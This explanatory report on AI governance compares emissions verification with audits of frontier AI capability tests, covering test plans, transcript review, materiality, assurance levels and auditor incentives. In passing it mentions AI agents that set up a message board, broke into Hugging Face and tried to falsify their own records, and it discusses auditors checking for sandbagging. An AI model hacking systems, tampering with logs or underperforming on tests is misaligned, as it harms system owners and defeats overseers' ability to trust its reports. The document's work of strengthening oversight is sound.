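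The law does impose some duties earlier. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a model, so outsiders may get no time to object before the release. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The ExploitGym agents took much less time than that, setting up their message board and breaking into Hugging Face in less than a week.

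### Duties before release in the EU

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act, puts more of the work before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. At a minimum, developers who sign it must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess the model again.

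Developers must also settle the framework they will use for these decisions at least two weeks before the release. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that developers must send the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, a report on the model before it reaches the market. The regulator therefore learns about the risks while the developer can still hold the model back, although the developer decides whether those risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the full process also applies before a significant update.

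Besides that one assessment, the code has developers run lighter tests during development, at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. They also keep monitoring the model after release and take account of serious incidents. The code warns that evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident, so developers have to keep records beforehand. This precaution looks sensible given that the July agents tried to falsify their own records.

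The checks differ in how soon they happen and in what they can reveal:

| Check | When it happens | What it can catch | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of training and tests | During the work, with alerts in minutes or hours | Agents attacking real systems | Harmful actions that the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Full assessment under the EU code | Before release | Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, while the developer can still delay | Abilities that better tools reveal later, and research models never meant for release |
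| Incident report | Within days of discovery | Serious harm, perhaps early enough to limit it | Harm that nobody notices or that falls outside the legal definition |
| Independent investigation | Weeks or months after an incident | How a failure happened, including kinds nobody had tested for | Lost or falsified evidence, and questions outside the agreed scope |
| Annual audit in Illinois | Once a year from 2028 | Skipped procedures, weak controls and patterns across several releases | A dangerous model in time to stop its release |

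## Which parts of emissions verification carry over

An emissions verifier gives an opinion on the operator's report, but the regulator wants to know how much carbon dioxide the plant emitted. For the invented coal plant, verifying the report nearly answers the regulator's question. If the figures for coal, carbon and ash are sound and the operator applied the approved formula, the plant's emissions were close to 1,135,840 tonnes.

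An auditor could check the invented hacking test just as carefully and learn less. The auditor might confirm that the developer tested the right model on all 100 practice networks, left out no results and counted correctly, so the report that the model broke into 57 of them is accurate. But the regulator wants to know whether the model could break into a well-defended company, and the developer may have honestly misjudged that.

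The European Commission's verification regulation defines verification risk as the chance that a verifier wrongly approves a report. It depends on how prone the data are to error, how likely the company's own controls are to miss an error, and how likely the verifier is to miss it too. Auditors often multiply the three chances. If they are 30%, 40% and 25%, the chance that a material error remains in the report is 3%, compared with 12% without a verifier.

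An accurate report can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the chance of this is 1% for the coal plant and 20% for the hacking test. (All these percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the risks as independent.)

| Chance that the regulator is misled | Without a verifier | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | 13% | 4% |
| Hacking test | 30% | 22% |

The verifier reduces the risk by a similar number of percentage points in both cases, so AI test reports would be well worth checking. But most of the risk in the hacking test would remain.

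### A test plan agreed in advance

A coal plant's monitoring plan sets out how emissions will be measured before anyone knows the result. Before testing a model, a developer could similarly declare its tasks, harness, budget, number of attempts and the result that would count as reaching a capability threshold. The developer's plan would also state its assumptions, such as that the practice networks resemble real ones and that an attacker would spend no more than $10,000. An auditor could then see whether the developer had dropped a test or moved the threshold after seeing the scores.

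In the EU system, a verifier can refuse a satisfactory opinion if the regulator hasn't approved the operator's monitoring plan. The verifier must also report any breach of the monitoring rules, even if the regulator approved the plan that allowed it. AI testing would need the same rule, because a regulator could easily approve a test that later turned out to be too weak.

A fixed plan doesn't suit elicitation well, because testers often discover during a test which tools the model lacks. The plan could therefore set a minimum set of tools and attempts, which testers could add to but not reduce, and they would report every score. A coal operator free to add methods could try several and pick the lowest total, but a developer would gain nothing from that freedom if the highest genuine score counted.

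Deciding whether to approve the plan would be harder. A regulator can compare a coal plant's formula with settled chemistry, but nobody can tell from a document whether 100 practice networks are a good substitute for real ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, if the developer gave the hacking model a new scanning tool a month after the audit, customers would know not to rely on the old conclusion.

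### From the score back to the transcripts

An emissions verifier traces figures back to records such as delivery notes. For an AI test, the primary records are the transcripts of each run and the logs showing which model ran, with which tools and filters. An auditor could open the 57 successful runs and check whether the model really broke in. A review like this halved METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon.

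The auditor could also compare the number of runs the developer reported to the number it started. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures, patterns in a model's output that help identify it, to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use.

Failed runs need at least as much attention as successful ones, because an avoidable failure makes the model look safer. Suppose the auditor reads 20 of the 43 failures and finds that five happened because the scanning tool crashed. About 11 of the 43 probably failed for that reason, so the score could have been as high as 68. An emissions verifier who finds an error in a sample must ask what caused it, then decide whether to check more records and which data the operator has to correct. In the AI test, the developer could repair the tool and rerun the affected networks.

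None of this works unless the developer keeps the records where the model can't alter them. Even a complete set of transcripts covers only the attempts somebody made, whereas complete weighbridge tickets account for all the coal. An auditor can't learn from the transcripts what the model would have done with a tool that nobody gave it.

### When an error is large enough to matter

Because the EU's materiality levels are percentages of emissions, a verifier can add errors together. If missing deliveries account for 1.2% of the coal plant's emissions and a laboratory mistake for another 1%, the total exceeds the plant's 2% level, though neither error does alone. A verifier of AI tests has no comparable way to add up errors such as a missing transcript and a safety filter that someone forgot to switch off.

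Measuring the share of the test affected wouldn't work either. Suppose the developer leaves two of the 100 networks out of its report, which is only 2% of the test. If those two were the only ones built to resemble a well-defended company, and the model broke into both, the report omits the test's most important result.

The regulation's definition of a material misstatement is a better starting point because it includes not just errors above the percentage but any error that could affect how the regulator treats the report. For AI, an error could count as material if correcting it might change the conclusion about whether the model has reached a capability threshold or which safeguards it needs. The two missing networks would then be material, but a few miscounted failures on easy networks probably wouldn't be.

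Some errors could count as material automatically, such as testing the wrong version of the model or leaving out a successful attack. This would spare auditors from arguing about how much difference each error made.

In other cases, two competent auditors might still disagree about whether one more success would have changed the developer's decision. It would help to state in the test plan which results would change it. But a materiality rule covers only errors in the report. Under the emissions rules, measurement uncertainty that the approved plan allows isn't a misstatement, and uncertainty from a harness that everyone considered adequate probably wouldn't be one either. The permitted uncertainty for the plant's coal is at most 1.5%, whereas nobody knows how large the uncertainty is for the hacking test.

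### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose are the nearest AI equivalent of the EU's accuracy tiers. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion and how much the auditor still has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They can use several versions of the model, switch off its safety classifiers and read a limited number of internal documents. They run their own tests, which could reveal that the hacking model writes working attack code. But they take most of the company's statements at face value and would miss abilities that show up only with sophisticated elicitation. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is close to the weaker form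 of audit in which the auditor states only that they found nothing wrong.

An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes at least several months. Auditors get partial access to the inside of the system, see samples of training and testing logs, and interview staff. They rerun some of the developer's tests, look for sandbagging, and check how staff make decisions in practice. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they assume the parts they didn't examine resemble the parts they did, and that the developer isn't actively deceiving them.

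At AAL-3 (high assurance), the lead auditor works with the company for several years. The auditors have full access to every model and can examine any decision, and automated monitoring alerts them to changes. They should be able to detect most concealment, including large secret training runs if the company's compute records are good enough. A company that had tampered with the monitoring equipment might still fool them.

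AAL-4, very high assurance, is for cases where the company may be determined to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

| Level | Rough cost | When it might be feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
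|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain.

Higher accuracy tiers allow less uncertainty about a plant's fuel, while higher assurance levels mainly make it harder for a company to mislead its auditor. The higher assurance levels also help somewhat in measuring a model's capability, since auditors with deeper access can remove every safeguard and look for sandbagging inside the model. But an AAL-4 audit of an honest developer could still underestimate what its model can do if nobody had thought of the right way to use the model.

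It is also less clear which level a developer should have to meet. Emissions rules set the required level based on a plant's size and a price per tonne, but nobody has a price per unit of AI risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers, and otherwise leave the choice open.

### Repeat measurements in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on random re-measurement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire auditors, who are supposed to measure air and water pollution during three visits a year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.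 Many auditors were apparently skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to the new system for two years. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
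- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Overall, 73% of the auditors' figures were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' figures.

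Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from choosing better auditors.

The plants' pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear a severe penalty, but the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

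The experiment can't show how much of this came from the repeat measurements, because all the plants in the new system got the whole package. One clue is that reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay began to depend on the repeats. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative evidence that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a surprise measurement at one of their plants.

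They argue that the parts of the package reinforce each other. Auditors who got higher pay without any checks could keep the money and go on inventing numbers. If there were checks but plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable.

### When the repeat is another lower bound

Repeating a random sample of tests would also work well for catching invented AI test results. If an auditor fakes five tests and inspectors repeat a random 20% of all the tests, the inspectors have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of picking at least one fake. With ten fakes, the chance is 89%.

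An AI test is in one respect easier to repeat than a factory measurement, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the model and the harness, while the factory's pollution may have changed since the first visit. Chance still affects the score, so two honestly conducted runs of the hacking test could differ by about 14 networks. A drop from 57 to 50 would be unremarkable, but a drop to 35 would be a good reason to read the transcripts.

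The accuracy bonus transfers less well. Rewarding auditors for matching the repeat measurement made sense in Gujarat because both measurements estimated the same pollution. A capability score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If the model broke into 70 networks with an auditor's clever method but only 57 with the inspectors' ordinary harness, a matching rule would penalise the auditor for doing better work, and auditors would soon learn to use the same harness as the inspectors.

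A fairer rule would penalise an auditor only when the inspectors found a genuine success that the auditor had missed. The inspectors would have to use tools and a budget available when the auditor did the work. Otherwise a careful auditor could be penalised for missing something that only a tool released a month later could find.

Under this rule, the higher genuine score would stand. If the two scores agreed, inspectors could be fairly sure that the auditor had run the test, but they would learn little about whether the model could do more. In Gujarat, a close match was also good evidence of how much the plant was polluting.

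### What the auditor signs

An AI auditor could sign one opinion on the developer's report and another on the model's capability. In the first, the auditor would state with reasonable assurance that the developer ran the declared tests and reported them faithfully. In the second, the auditor would have to be more cautious, stating that testers with certain tools and a certain budget had found no way to get the model to show the capability. If the auditor combined both into one favourable sentence, readers could easily mistake assurance about the report for assurance about the model.

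If a developer denied an AI auditor access, the auditor could state, as an emissions verifier can, that the scope of the work was too limited. The regulator could then treat the model as having reached the threshold until the developer produced better evidence. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Emissions verifiers also recommend improvements to the operator's procedures. The following year, the verifier checks whether the operator made them and, if not, whether errors have become more likely. An AI auditor could recommend keeping logs out of the model's reach or reviewing every failed run for technical faults. These procedures would carry over from one model to the next. But an auditor can't require the developer to turn a score of 57 into an exact measure of hacking ability, because nobody knows how to do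 that.

An EU regulator can ask to see the verifier's internal file, which must explain how the verifier judged whether each error was material. This power would be even more useful in AI testing, where more of the conclusion depends on judgement.

### What governments have adopted so far

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Of the features of emissions verification, the laws adopt the written opinion most fully. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that one of them, AB 1405, requires audit reports to give the scope, the results with supporting documents, the limitations of the work and measures to fix any deficiencies. Auditors must sign the report and keep it, with its documents,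 for at least ten years. They can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months.

From 2029, only registered auditors will be able to audit the controls AI companies need to comply with state law. To register, an auditor mostly supplies information about itself. The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for auditors who can demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. This credential resembles the accreditation of emissions verifiers more closely than registration does.

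But neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the industry can't "simply grade its own homework", but a developer can still skip the audit and assess its own models. SB 813 does offer an incentive, because a company sued by a model's victims can cite an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Another California law from the same month, SB 1119, does require independent child safety audits for companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

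Newsom may want to go further. On 18 September, he ordered a state agency to recommend by 16 November whether to place auditors inside the leading AI companies, and whether auditors should check those companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

According to TNW, an EU scientific panel of 60 independent experts began work on 1 June 2026. The panel can issue an alert about a model that poses a specific risk across the EU, which activates the European Commission's powers to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel could therefore help investigators get primary records, and perhaps repeat a test. Its role is more like a regulator's spot check than a verifier's yearly review, because it acts only after someone suspects a problem.

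Six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law. Mondaq describes the approach as favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

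None of these arrangements is known to include random repeat tests or a regulator's approval of test plans.

### Who should choose the auditor

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Under Gujarat's old system, plants chose and paid their auditors, and many auditors filed false readings even though they needed certificates and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Operators in the EU's emissions trading system also hire their own verifiers, but under stricter supervision.

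In one example from AI, the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face relied on OpenAI for both the credits and the model that did most of the reading.

People who would let developers choose their own auditors can reply that the alternatives are impractical. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and assigning them at random might send a hacking specialist to assess biological weapons. It also takes an auditor months to learn a developer's systems, and a new auditor every year would mean sharing confidential information with more and more people. Duflo and colleagues accept a version of this argument, suggesting that auditors might need assignments longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

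Brundage and colleagues propose managing the conflict of interest in stages. Auditors would disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit work and the industry, and use standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable opinion. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

Despite the practical difficulties, the developer doesn't have to choose its own auditor. A public body could keep a list of qualified auditors for each specialty, assign each developer an auditor for three years, and pay the auditor from a charge on all developers. A developer could still object to an auditor that worked for a competitor.

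The case for doing this is stronger for AI than for coal. If a lenient verifier approves a false coal tonnage, an inspector can still find the invoices later, but a lenient AI auditor who makes only a weak attempt at elicitation may write a report that contains no false statements.

Independent assignment wouldn't be enough on its own, though, because an AI auditor with perfect incentives may still not know how to find everything a model can do. Better incentives helped a lot in Gujarat because the auditors there knew how to measure pollution and often chose not to.

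### The six features compared

| Emissions verification | Counterpart for AI | What it would establish | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved monitoring plan | Test plan declared in advance, with its assumptions | The developer didn't drop tests or move the threshold after seeing the results | Nobody can confirm from the plan that the tasks represent the real danger |
| Tracing figures to primary records | Checking scores against transcripts and logs | The model earned the reported successes, and the developer reported every run | The records cover only what testers tried |
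| Materiality level of 2% or 5% | Asking whether an error could change the safety decision | Which errors the developer has to correct before anyone relies on the report | Auditors may disagree, and a weak harness may not count as an error |
| Accuracy tiers | Four AI Assurance Levels | How far the auditor has ruled out mistakes and deception by the company | No level gives a margin of error for the capability |
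| Random re-measurement | Surprise repeats of a sample of tests | The auditor ran the tests and didn't invent scores | Two matching scores can both be too low |
| Written opinion and improvements | Separate opinions on the report and the capability, with follow-up | What the auditor is vouching for, and whether the developer fixed its procedures | The opinion on capability holds only for the tools and budget used |
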